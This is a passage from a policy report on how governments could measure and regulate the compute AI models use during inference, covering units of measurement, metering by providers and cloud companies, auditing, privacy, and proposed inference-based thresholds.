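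Regulating companies avoids several problems with counting compute. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each below any threshold, and the system could be more dangerous than one large model. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from using the two together. It might also use a model only internally, to trade on financial markets. Company regulation could cover all these cases regardless of how much compute a particular model used in training or inference. The developer could report regularly on any major new capabilities in its systems. Ord thinks this approach may also be attractive because companies can use inference to improve models they have not released.

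The obvious way to evade the rule is to divide the spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that so few firms could be at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot.

Small, efficient developers are harder to deal with. At DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million per run, a company could pay for nearly 180 training runs like DeepSeek-V3's before it reached $1 billion, although its research would cost extra. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their rule may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate rule for such developers while there are only a few, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their spending test also omits people who only run models. A group that rents chips to get one answer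 from an open-weight model may spend nothing on research and development, yet such groups matter most when a single excellent answer is enough to cause harm.

A combined rule would cover any company that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold and regulate its activities as a whole. California's law, passed two months after the paper appeared, partly follows this design because some of its duties extend to a large developer's internal use of models. A combined rule would still not cover a developer whose models all stay below the threshold.

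### Gains from tools and data

Goemans and colleagues argue that inference is only one of several ways to improve a model after its developer has finished training it. They call these "non-model gains" and distinguish three that matter now:

- inference gain, from more computation during use
- systems gain, from tools, surrounding software, groups of cooperating agents or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose
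- asset gain, from things the original developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised equipment

Google DeepMind's Big Sleep is an example of systems gain. It combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2025. Building such a system takes skill and some computation, but once the design is known, anyone can copy it.

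An inference meter would miss much of this. Hooker points out that a user can give a model whole books or sensitive biological data to read during use. For the invented model with 100 billion active parameters, reading 2 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, leaving aside the extra computation for long texts. A 50-million-token attempt at a cyber task takes 10^19 FLOP, 25 times as much, even though the smaller request could easily be the dangerous one.

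Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues for the finding that specialised data can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute. Hooker cites the same study for 5- to 20-fold gains from a group of inference techniques. These figures come from particular tasks, so they do not establish that specialised data generally matters more than inference techniques. But they suggest that a government tracking only inference compute could overlook some of the largest gains.

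Skeptics reply that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra inference can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which are the models current thresholds target. Goemans and colleagues answer that more people can achieve dangerous results as the minimum level of available capability rises, even if the best results still require the best models. They want governments to keep regulating models and to add rules for companies, cloud providers and important systems built on those models. Critics might call this a patchwork that spreads scarce staff too thinly, a risk the paper acknowledges.

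### What tracking could detect

Caputo comes closer to the last premise than Ord does. He suggests counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would tell the regulator when somebody used more compute to run a model than was used to train it, unless the regulator had authorised the use or trusted the user.

This rule would catch some uses and miss others. The invented model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so using that much compute for inference would trigger a report. If a company ran a million copies, each generating 100 tokens a second, they would use about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reach the trigger in a little over five days. That many copies could do the work of a very large organisation, and neither testing the model nor measuring its training compute would reveal that they were running.

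A single answer would not reach the trigger even if it took a lot of computation. An attempt with 630 times as much computation as AISI's 50-million-token attempts would take 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the trigger. A much lower trigger would also catch mathematicians, programmers and security companies with legitimate uses for long computations. Caputo accepts that dangerous uses may not take enough computation to stand out from safe ones, and that the regulator would have to learn something about what each customer was doing. Goemans and colleagues have the same doubt about looking for unusual patterns of computation, and think it would work better alongside other evidence, such as an automated warning about a request's content.

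In the Forethought essay, Ord objects more generally that a threshold that included inference would depend on how each person used the model. Training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, because they separate models that could be dangerous from those that could not. If inference counted, the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know in advance which rules applied.

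The objection is strong against counting inference toward the figure that decides a model's legal status. It is weaker against a separate duty to report large amounts of inference, because that duty could fall on whoever runs the computation and leave the model's status unchanged. Such reports would suit harms that require many copies of a model running at once. For a harm that requires one excellent answer, testing the model's capabilities with as much compute as an attacker could afford would give more warning, and would give it before release.

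## Choosing a unit for inference compute

A duty to report heavy use would cover everything a company's chips did over a month, while a laboratory test with a fixed compute budget would cover what a model can do on one task. Both would need a measure of inference compute, but the term can refer to either of these or to two other quantities, even excluding the text that models generate for training.

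### Four quantities under one name

- Compute per answer is what a model uses on a single request. It shows how much work went into one response.
- Compute per completed task adds up all attempts, including failures, and divides the sum by the number of successes. It shows what a result costs.
- The useful maximum is the amount beyond which more compute hardly improves a model's results. It shows how far a user can raise the model's performance without further training.
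- Total use is all the inference compute that a model, or a company, uses for everyone in a given period. It shows how much work the model is doing in the world.

Compute per answer and compute per completed task can differ greatly. In Epoch AI's test on the Erdős problems, the average cost per solved problem was more than 30 times the cost of the most expensive successful attempt. Researchers also differ in how they account for failures. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) divides total computation by the number of tasks attempted, while *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) divides total energy by the number of verified completions. If a model spends 10^15 FLOP on each of 100 tasks and completes 20, the average is 10^15 FLOP per task attempted and 5 × 10^15 FLOP per task completed.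 If it completes none, compute per completed task is undefined.

The useful maximum is harder to define because performance often keeps rising slowly. Ord notes that inference scaling usually looks like a straight line only because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal gains require exponentially more tokens. A regulator would have to choose a cutoff, such as the budget beyond which ten times as much compute adds less than two percentage points on a named test. Under that rule, AISI's averages imply a useful maximum of no more than about 16,000 tokens for medical questions and above 1 million for advanced mathematics.

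How the compute is used also matters, because gains from repeated attempts level off sooner without a reliable checker. A useful maximum is therefore specific to a combination of model, task and method. It must also be reported with the score reached at that budget, because a weak model can benefit from a lot of compute and still perform badly.

Total token use measures the reach of AI models, not their capability. China's National Data Administration put daily use at more than 140 trillion tokens by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024 (cited in Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026, *Token-as-a-Utility*). This 1,400-fold increase does not mean that any model became 1,400 times as capable. If each token took as much computation as one from DeepSeek-V3, the March 2026 total would be about 10^25 FLOP a day, the same as the EU's training threshold. Even as a measure of reach, the total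 is incomplete without the number of users, because 140 trillion tokens could come from 1.4 billion people using 100,000 each or from 1.4 million agents using 100 million each.

### A worked example

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. By the formula for inference compute, generating 100,000 tokens takes:

2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 10^5 = 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives a speed of 60 tokens a second for this model, so such an answer takes about 28 minutes. Training used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so about 440 million of these answers would use as much compute as the training run. If 10 million people each requested one a day, total inference compute would overtake training compute in about 44 days.

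This estimate leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to the ones before it. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' formula, attention adds about L × d × T² FLOP for an answer of T tokens to a short prompt, where L is the number of layers in the model and d is the width of its attention mechanism. In an illustrative model with 60 layers and a width of 16,000, attention adds only about 1 per cent to the computation for a 1,000-token answer. For a 100,000-token answer, it adds 9.6 × 10^15 FLOP, more than the original estimate. The total rises to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP, so about 190 million such answers would use as much computation as the training run.

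The same correction would be far too large for some newer models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the computation for each generated token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 to 1 million tokens. A regulator would need a formula for each type of model, or a measured figure from the developer.

Reading the prompt also takes computation. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) applies the factor of 2 per parameter to both prompt and output tokens, while Ellis-Mohr and colleagues apply it only to output tokens. For a 99,000-token document and a 1,000-token answer, including the document makes this part of the count 100 times as large. Reading and writing can take different amounts of computation per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

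### Tokens, FLOP, chip-hours, energy and money

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Providers already record them | Work per token varies between models | Basic records from which to calculate other units |
| FLOP | Comparable with training thresholds | Attention and number formats need agreed rules | Compute per answer and useful maximum |
| Chip-hours | Operators know how long their chips run | Depend on the chip and how efficiently it runs | Total use |
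| Energy | Physical meters can measure it for a whole site | Depends on what the measurement includes | Cross-check on total use |
| Money | Shows what a user can afford | Prices include margins and change quickly | Cost per completed task |

Token counts are the easiest to obtain. All four large providers that Ansari surveyed record input, output, cached and reasoning tokens separately. But generating a token with DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 14 times as much computation as with gpt-oss-20b. The number of tokens in a text also depends on how a model divides up words, and Aun and colleagues cite differences of up to 15 times between languages for the same content. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) aptly calls the token an "economic accounting unit".

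The measured usage of cached text depends heavily on the unit. When an agent reads the same document repeatedly, the provider can store the intermediate results and skip most of the computation. A cached token then requires almost no FLOP except for attention. But Aun and colleagues calculate that it still takes 64 per cent as much machine time as a new token when the model goes on to generate 420 tokens, because the chip has to fetch the stored results from memory at each step. The price they cite for a cached token is only 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a new one.

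FLOP counts avoid differences in price and tokenisation, but they are ambiguous when models use lower-precision arithmetic. Chips can often perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, so some developers give 8-bit operations less weight. DeepSeek used two conventions in the same year. *DeepSeek-V4* measures computation in 8-bit equivalents, while *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. The same 8-bit work therefore counts for twice as much in the earlier paper. *DeepSeek-V4* also notes that existing hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, so the right weight depends on the chip.

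For regulation, a raw count reported with its number format is better than a weighted count. Under a weighted count, an operator could cut its reported compute to a quarter by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, even if the answers hardly changed.

Chip-hours are a poor measure of the compute behind a single answer. DeepSeek-V3's training used 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP a second for each chip. At that rate, one chip would take 22 seconds to generate the 100,000-token answer, not counting attention. But generation is much less efficient than training, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step. A chip that serves 32 requests together can read most of those weights once for all of them, rather than 32 times as it would if it served the requests one after another.

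Aun and colleagues prove that, because of this sharing, no meter for individual requests can give readings that add up, don't depend on other customers' traffic, and exactly match the resources used. They estimate the effect of sharing at a factor of 10 to 100. The proof is a strong argument against using chip-hours or energy to measure a single answer. It doesn't rule out FLOP, because an answer takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic however many requests share the chip. FLOP counts add up and don't depend on other customers' traffic, but they don't exactly match the resources used.

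Aun and colleagues propose a reference unit based on the work of generating one token with Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, under fixed conditions. In their simulation, calibrated on three Nvidia chips, token counts mispriced customers' usage by a factor of 7.36. The reference unit reduced this to 2.39, and a later correction for chip sharing reduced it to 1.06. This would make bills fairer, but a regulator interested in capability has little reason to adjust for how busy a chip was.

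Sharing is no longer a problem when measuring total use, because the operator can add up the hours of all its chips. Multiplying those hours by the chips' rated speed gives an upper limit on the FLOP they performed.

Energy figures depend on what they include. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), public estimates of energy per query differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because some cover only the AI chips and others add the rest of the system. Even for Aun and colleagues' reference token, the chip board's measured energy is 0.242 joules, while a calculated figure that allows for the host computer is 0.34 joules. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) subtracts the power a chip draws when idle, which lowers the figure further. Outsiders usually have to estimate energy use. *Token Arena* (2026) bases its estimates on a chip's rated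 power, its assumed utilisation and the speed of the service, because its developers cannot enter the providers' data centres.

Money is the best unit for estimating what an attacker could afford, but a poor one for a permanent threshold. A provider's price reflects its profit margin and any discount. The cost of a fixed level of performance also falls so quickly, by Ruiloba Portilla's estimates, that a $10,000 limit would allow much more each year. That change is useful in a capability test, because attackers benefit from falling prices too, but in a reporting rule it would let more and more computation go unreported.

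### Objections that apply to every unit

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that inference compute is not a sufficient basis for regulating advanced agents, meaning systems that plan and act over many steps. His objections are strongest against rules that use a FLOP count to infer danger, and matter less when a regulator uses the count to describe a test or report total use.

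Osogami points out that scaling laws for inference are much less established than those for training. Researchers have tested only some techniques, and the gains depend on the model and the difficulty of the task. No accounting convention can solve this, so for now a rule that presumes danger once somebody uses a certain number of FLOP on a task cannot work. Even without a general law, a regulator can find the maximum useful amount of compute for a particular model and task by experiment.

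Several parties can also run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps unknowingly. If 100 groups make one independent attempt each, the chance of at least one success is the same as if one group made 100 attempts, but each group's record would show only one. A convention can combine the records of companies under common control or in a formal partnership, but not those of strangers. A limit per user therefore cannot ensure that a dangerous result stays unlikely. A measure of total use would include every attempt, but only if somebody could add up the records of all the operators.

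It is often unclear where one run ends and another begins, because an agent may save its results for later use or pass them to another agent. One workable convention is for the operator to count each computation once, when it happens, and total each account's computation over a fixed period, such as 30 days. The period would be arbitrary, and a patient user could spread a long search over several periods to stay below a limit. Spreading out searches this way would weaken a limit on individual tasks more than it would weaken a report of total use.

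Retrieved material is a more serious problem, because an agent may look up information that took a great deal of computation to produce. A person who downloads a finished software exploit, for example, needs almost no inference compute, however long the original search took. Whether or not a convention counts the earlier work, a low count isn't evidence that the user lacks a dangerous capability, so any rule that treats low inference use as proof of safety fails.

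Osogami's last objection is that some systems learn as they work. An agent might train its underlying model on the steps it found through a long search, and then need much less inference compute to get the same result. The operator could count the compute used in the search as training compute, under a rule like the one for generated training data. But the useful maximum measured at release would no longer apply, and testers would have to measure it again.

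Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, a regulator would permit sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions were very safe. Some of his own objections also apply to this proposal. Developers would define what counts as an action, and he has no solution for agents that happen to work together without coordinating. He also suggests that generating tokens and reasoning internally may not need to count as actions, in which case a model could reason for a billion tokens and produce a dangerous document in a single action.

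### Accounting rules

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting the cost and compute of developing a model. Its definition of development excludes a company's operations, so applying the principles to deployed models goes beyond their original purpose, but most still apply without much change.

| Principle | Application to inference compute |
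|---|---|
| Count everything the project uses | Include failed attempts, rejected answers and the models that check answers |
| Exclude free, open resources made by others | Leave out the computation behind public documents, but count paid queries to other companies' models |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Leave out filters that only screen for dangerous requests |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Accept token counts multiplied by a documented FLOP figure per token |
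| Require itemised reports | List generated, newly read and cached tokens separately |
| Set independent thresholds for cost and compute | Let either a large bill or a large FLOP count trigger a report |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Revise the FLOP figures as models and chips change |

Suppose an agent built on the model in the worked example makes five attempts at a task and succeeds once. In each attempt, it reads 200,000 tokens, 150,000 of them from the cache, and generates 100,000. If we ignore attention, generating the output of the successful attempt took 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP. Processing all the tokens that the model generated or newly read across the five attempts took 5.6 × 10^16. Counting cached tokens as new work would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^17, 15 times the lowest count. The middle figure best fits the principle of counting everything used, because it includes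 the computation in the failed attempts and excludes the cached tokens, which took little computation.

The exemption for open resources is a workable rule for retrieved material, but a company could exploit it by publishing its intermediate results and then downloading them, so that the compute used to produce them wouldn't count. Casper and colleagues suggest closing a similar loophole in development by counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months.

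Without the exemption for safety work, an operator could lower its reported compute by switching off its monitoring. But checking often improves performance too, so a filter that only blocks requests for weapons would qualify for the exemption, while a model that checks answers for mistakes would not. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can examine.

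Itemised reports would also show which figures are reliable. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark built from data on many models, grades its compute figures as reported by the source, derived under documented assumptions, based on a substitute measure, or unavailable. The grades are useful because labels can be wrong. In one of the benchmark's datasets, a column labelled as FLOP contained only parameter counts.

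Separate thresholds for cost and compute are useful when one of the two is unknown. A company that buys answers from a closed model knows what it paid but not how much computation the seller used. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips can count the FLOP but isn't billed for each answer.

Casper and colleagues suggest updating standards every three or six months, which could make older reports hard to compare with newer ones. Aun and colleagues avoid this problem in billing by keeping the underlying token counts in each record, so an operator can exactly recalculate old entries when the conversion factors change. If regulators also required records to keep token counts, they could revise their rules for attention or caching and still compare inference compute from year to year.

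## Who would meter inference compute, and whether the figures could be checked

Suppose a law firm checks contracts with an application that relies on another company's model. A lawyer uploads a contract. The application adds instructions and sends the text to the model provider, which runs the model on chips in a data centre and returns an answer. Up to four businesses handle the request, and each has different information about the computation.

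| Business | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Application maker | The user, the task and the token counts that the provider returns | The model's size and the chips it ran on |
| Model provider | The application maker's account, the text, the token counts and the model's size | The end user's identity, and any part of the task sent to another provider |
| Cloud company that rents out chips | The customer, the number of chips, the hours and the volume of network traffic | The text, the token counts and the purpose |
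| Data-centre operator | The electricity that the site or a tenant's equipment uses | Anything about a single request |

Only the model provider can easily turn token counts into FLOP, because the calculation requires the model's size. The cloud company can calculate an upper limit from chip-hours. A regulator can compare the two figures, but they are independent only if different companies own the model and the data centre. Compute per completed task is even harder to measure, because an agent may send parts of a job to several providers. The application maker could add the parts together, but it doesn't know how large the models are.

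Some companies have more than one role. Google and Amazon sell access to other developers' models through their own platforms. According to Ansari, Google stores prompts and answers for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy. Google therefore has a record of use that the developer does not control.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy rates twenty ways of governing AI models while people use them. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven restrict use. The ratings rely on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

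| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Token counts, reasoning-token counts, account identity, rate limits |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2 | Proof from a chip of what code it ran; logs of which experts a model used |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer; a certificate for each answer |
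| Speculative | No working product exists | 1 | Energy use per request |

Token counting is rated as deployable because providers already do it to bill customers, but the rating does not mean that the figures would be reliable if an operator were dishonest. A customer can count the words in an answer, but some providers hide the reasoning behind it. OpenAI shows only summaries of it, so customers have to trust the company's count of reasoning tokens, the part of the bill that grows when a model thinks for longer. Similarly, location records show the region to which a provider sent a request, but do not prove which chips processed it.

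Ansari's rating for energy monitoring looks inconsistent with the one for expert logs. Ansari rates expert logs as near-term because providers have the data, although none of them shares it. Providers also have unshared power readings from data centres and chips, yet Ansari rates energy monitoring as speculative. A better reason for the low rating is that requests share chips, which makes the energy used by any one request hard to define.

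Ansari also rated each of the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining four roles with three levels of resources. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Seventeen are inadequate and three are partial against a state that runs models itself, because it can use its own machines and avoid the commercial platforms where the meters and filters operate.

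The ratings for dishonest companies matter more for a domestic reporting rule. Ansari considers account identification the only monitoring mechanism adequate against a dishonest operator, and only when the operator has few resources. Neither kind of token counting is adequate at any level of resources. Token counts help a provider monitor its customers, but they are weak evidence for a regulator monitoring the provider.

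These are mainly Ansari's own judgements. A second rater checked the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, both of which Ansari had rated as deployable. Accepting those ratings would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the two raters scored 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Nobody checked the ratings against adversaries. Ansari also searched the providers' documents for keywords rather than reading them in full.

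### Cloud companies as record-keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that supply computing power should help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify what customers tell the regulator, and cut off customers who break the rules.

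Cloud companies already hold much of the necessary information. They know who pays, which chips the customer has and how long the chips run. Heim and colleagues think this data would probably be enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute used. It would not show what text a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To check either, the cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data.

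The proposal is designed for customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Heim and colleagues leave out services that sell access to ready-made models, such as the one the law firm's application uses, though they add that the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. The cloud company could report how much compute the model provider rented, but it would know nothing about the law firm.

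If the scheme extended to the model provider's customers, it would have to meter millions of small inference requests, many of them generated by software, whereas a training run may involve one customer renting thousands of chips for months. Suppose a shop's help desk sends a million requests in a month to the invented model with 100 billion active parameters. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, the model generates a billion tokens and uses 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Twenty attempts to find a software flaw, at 50 million tokens each, use the same amount, so a monthly total for each account would not distinguish the two uses.

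A model provider's identity checks also cover only the account holder, which may be an application maker with a million users of its own. To trace heavy use to a person, a government would have to require application makers to keep records too.

Ansari takes encouragement from financial regulation, where banks in more than 200 jurisdictions check customers and report suspicious transactions. That system took thirty years to build and depends on governments sharing information and revising reporting thresholds. Banks also have better evidence to work with, because they can see who receives a payment, while a model provider usually doesn't know what happens to an answer after sending it.

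Cloud records are most useful for large totals. Caputo suggests that a cloud company report any customer who uses more compute to run a model than its developer used to train it. The company could do this without information about individual requests, but it would have to know which model the customer was running and how much compute its training took.

Another obstacle is that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would need help from other governments to obtain records from most of them. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which AI developers ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance.

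### Telling inference from training

Some proposals depend on knowing what an entire data centre is doing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The following month, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, put forward several tentative plans in *How to pace the US frontier*.

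One plan would have each leading company use at least 70 per cent of its compute for inference for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models while developing new ones more slowly. They would also have a reason to exaggerate their inference figures, because high figures would count in their favour.

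The shares would have to be very accurate. If 5 of the 70 percentage points attributed to inference were really training, the company would have doubled the compute it spends on new capabilities. The European Commission allows a 30 per cent error for training compute. The same error in the inference share would be 21 percentage points, four times the allowance for capabilities research.

The result also depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP, so a law would have to specify the unit. Suppose a company assigns 70 of every 100 chips to inference, where they average 10 per cent of their rated speed, and 30 to research, where they average 40 per cent. Inference then takes 70 per cent of the chip-hours but only 37 per cent of the FLOP.

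Chip-hours and token counts together may still fail to expose a training run. Imagine a data centre with 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP a second. Over 30 days they could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator reports that the model with 100 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens for customers, which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Two explanations fit these figures:

- All the chips served customers, at an average of 8 per cent of their rated speed.
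- Half the chips served customers at 15 per cent of their rated speed, and the other half trained a new model at 40 per cent.

Both are plausible because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In the second case, the hidden training used 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in one month, about half the EU's threshold.

More detailed hardware data would help distinguish training from inference. Erben and colleagues say that tens of thousands of chips running for long enough on a fast network are evidence of a large training run. But Ansari points out that the largest models have also needed closely linked chips to answer requests. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder still, because the chips do the same work whether the output goes to customers or into training.

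For this reason, the AI Futures Project would add two rules. Companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customers' data or any other data they retained from serving customers. Otherwise, a company could pay a friendly customer to generate training material and count the work as external inference. Auditors would have to find out where the output went.

### Auditors and technical checks

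The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies, with the same access as a privileged employee. They would check that the claimed inference was real and that none of it fed back into training. The group thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but it prefers auditors. This has some precedent, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic.

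Without such access, a regulator can check the figures a company submits for inconsistencies. For training compute, Erben and colleagues propose comparing an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's size. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they suggest treating only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. They concede that this method cannot detect fraud, because the company supplies both sets of figures and can make them match.

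The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, described four technical approaches in August 2026:

- Devices attached to a data centre's equipment record limited data, such as power draw, from which an inspector infers the type of work.
- Secure hardware in the chips confirms what they ran without revealing the details.
- An automatic system repeats a small sample of the recorded work and compares the results.
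- A trusted AI system inspects confidential records, gives a minimal answer such as "no breach", and then loses its memory of them.

Rerunning a random sample of the recorded jobs can take little compute. If 1 per cent of those jobs are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But this tests only the recorded jobs. An operator could keep accurate records for most of its chips and none for the rest, so the inspector also needs an independent count of the chips and the hours they ran.

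Secure hardware is closest to commercial use. A protected area of the chip can sign a statement of which program it ran, and an outsider can check the signature. Google rents out machines with this feature, and Nvidia supports it on two generations of AI chips. Ansari found that none of the four providers offers it to customers who send requests to a model, and rates the method as near-term. It would only partly protect against a state, which might compromise the system that issues the signatures. Mathematical proofs would not depend on trusting the chip, but producing them for the largest models takes far too much computation.

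The Institute for Progress considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It wants the US government and AI companies to set up a consortium to speed up the work. Equipment is a large part of the cost, since one rack-sized system can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams received small clusters and made mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The consortium would also build a pilot data centre to find out whether the methods work together at a reasonable cost.

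The lack of mature technology is a much stronger objection to a treaty than to a national reporting rule. The AI Futures Project expects auditors and legal penalties to be enough for companies within the United States, because the government can question employees and punish lies. Two rival states cannot do that to each other, so they would need hardware that both trusted, such as devices that record traffic between machines. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres, a job that the Institute for Progress assigns to intelligence agencies.

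### Models on private machines

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider counts tokens and no cloud company sends a bill. The model's developer could join a trial and report its own use, but it would have no figures for other users. Ansari concludes that hardware is the only remaining point of control.

Hardware controls can reach large operations. Running a million copies of the model with 100 billion active parameters, each generating 100 tokens a second, takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second. If the chips average a tenth of their rated speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, the operator needs 200,000 of them. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations a second, which is the rated speed of about 100,000 such chips, half the number this operation needs. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could map large clusters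 using company disclosures and reports of large chip sales, with satellite images or energy data as a last resort.

A person who wants one excellent answer needs far fewer chips, perhaps only one, and a register of large clusters would not include those chips. Efficient models widen this gap in coverage because they do more on the same hardware. Ansari warns that any mechanism that identifies powerful use by the amount of computation will become less reliable as efficiency improves.

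### Privacy and trade secrets

The most informative records are also the most intrusive. An account's monthly token total reveals little about its owner. A log of each request shows when somebody was working and roughly how much they asked for. The text of the requests may contain medical details or legal advice, as a law firm's would. A regulator could measure total use without the text, but would probably need it to judge whether heavy use was dangerous.

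Ansari compares the monitoring of individual requests to communications surveillance, and says it is unclear whether existing privacy law permits it in enough detail to enforce a rule. A single request can also involve a user, a provider and a data centre in three countries, each with its own laws. Providers already keep some content to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps it for 30 days by default, but certain customers can arrange for it to store nothing. That arrangement could continue under a rule limited to token counts, but not under one that required providers to keep the text.

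Privacy also limits the technical checks. An inspector who repeats a request has to process its text, and a device that records network traffic may capture customers' data. Secure hardware could keep the text hidden during the check. An AI inspector could reveal only its conclusion, if both sides trusted it and could confirm that it had kept none of the data.

Publishing usage figures could expose companies' secrets. If the operator in the earlier example published both its token count and its FLOP, anyone could divide 2 × 10^24 by 10 trillion, halve the result and learn that its model has 100 billion active parameters. Competitors could tell from the token totals alone how much business it was doing. Companies might likewise keep their best methods out of safety experiments if they had to publish the code, so the AI Futures Project would let them withhold some details with an auditor's approval.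 For usage figures, an auditor could similarly see the token counts and the model's size, while the regulator published only totals for the whole industry.

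## Proposed rules that count inference compute

A regulator with reliable figures for inference compute still has to decide what rules to base on them. Researchers published at least five proposals in 2025 and 2026, none of which is in the law of the EU, California or New York. Two convert inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. The others set a lower training-compute threshold for models that can reason at length, require companies to declare and test an inference budget, or ration inference through tradable allowances.

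### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert a model's extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the model's actual training compute. Inference compute counts as extra if it exceeds that of a model trained at the Chinchilla ratio. On most tasks, two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference count as about two orders of training compute. In mathematics and coding, five to six orders of extra inference count as three to four orders of training compute. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, the law would treat the model as having crossed it.

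Their worked example contains an error. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of about 10^11 FLOP for inference, but its developer uses 10^15. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, convert it to two orders of training compute and arrive at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The increase is actually four orders. An earlier passage in the paper uses 10^14, which would make it three. The model crosses the EU's threshold either way. If gains continued at the same rate, the fourth order would make the total nearly five times as high, but Pistillo and Villalobos expect gains on most tasks to level off by then.

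The units cause more trouble, because the paper defines inference compute as the amount used for each request, but its baseline of 10^11 FLOP is roughly what such a model needs for a single token. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens uses more than 1,000 times the baseline. Read literally, the rule would count the model as a 10^26 FLOP model once it wrote a page or two of text. A workable version needs a baseline for a whole answer, and legislators would have to choose how long that answer is.

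Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a more general formula:

Score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With logarithms to base 10, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a to the score, and each tenfold increase in inference compute adds b. If a is 1 and b is 0.7, a tenfold increase in inference compute raises the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. Ord's rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses these weights. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call their formula "straightforward, albeit imperfect", and do not specify weights or a score at which legal duties would begin. According to Ansari, a researcher named Watson has proposed a broader weighted framework that also covers the software around a model.

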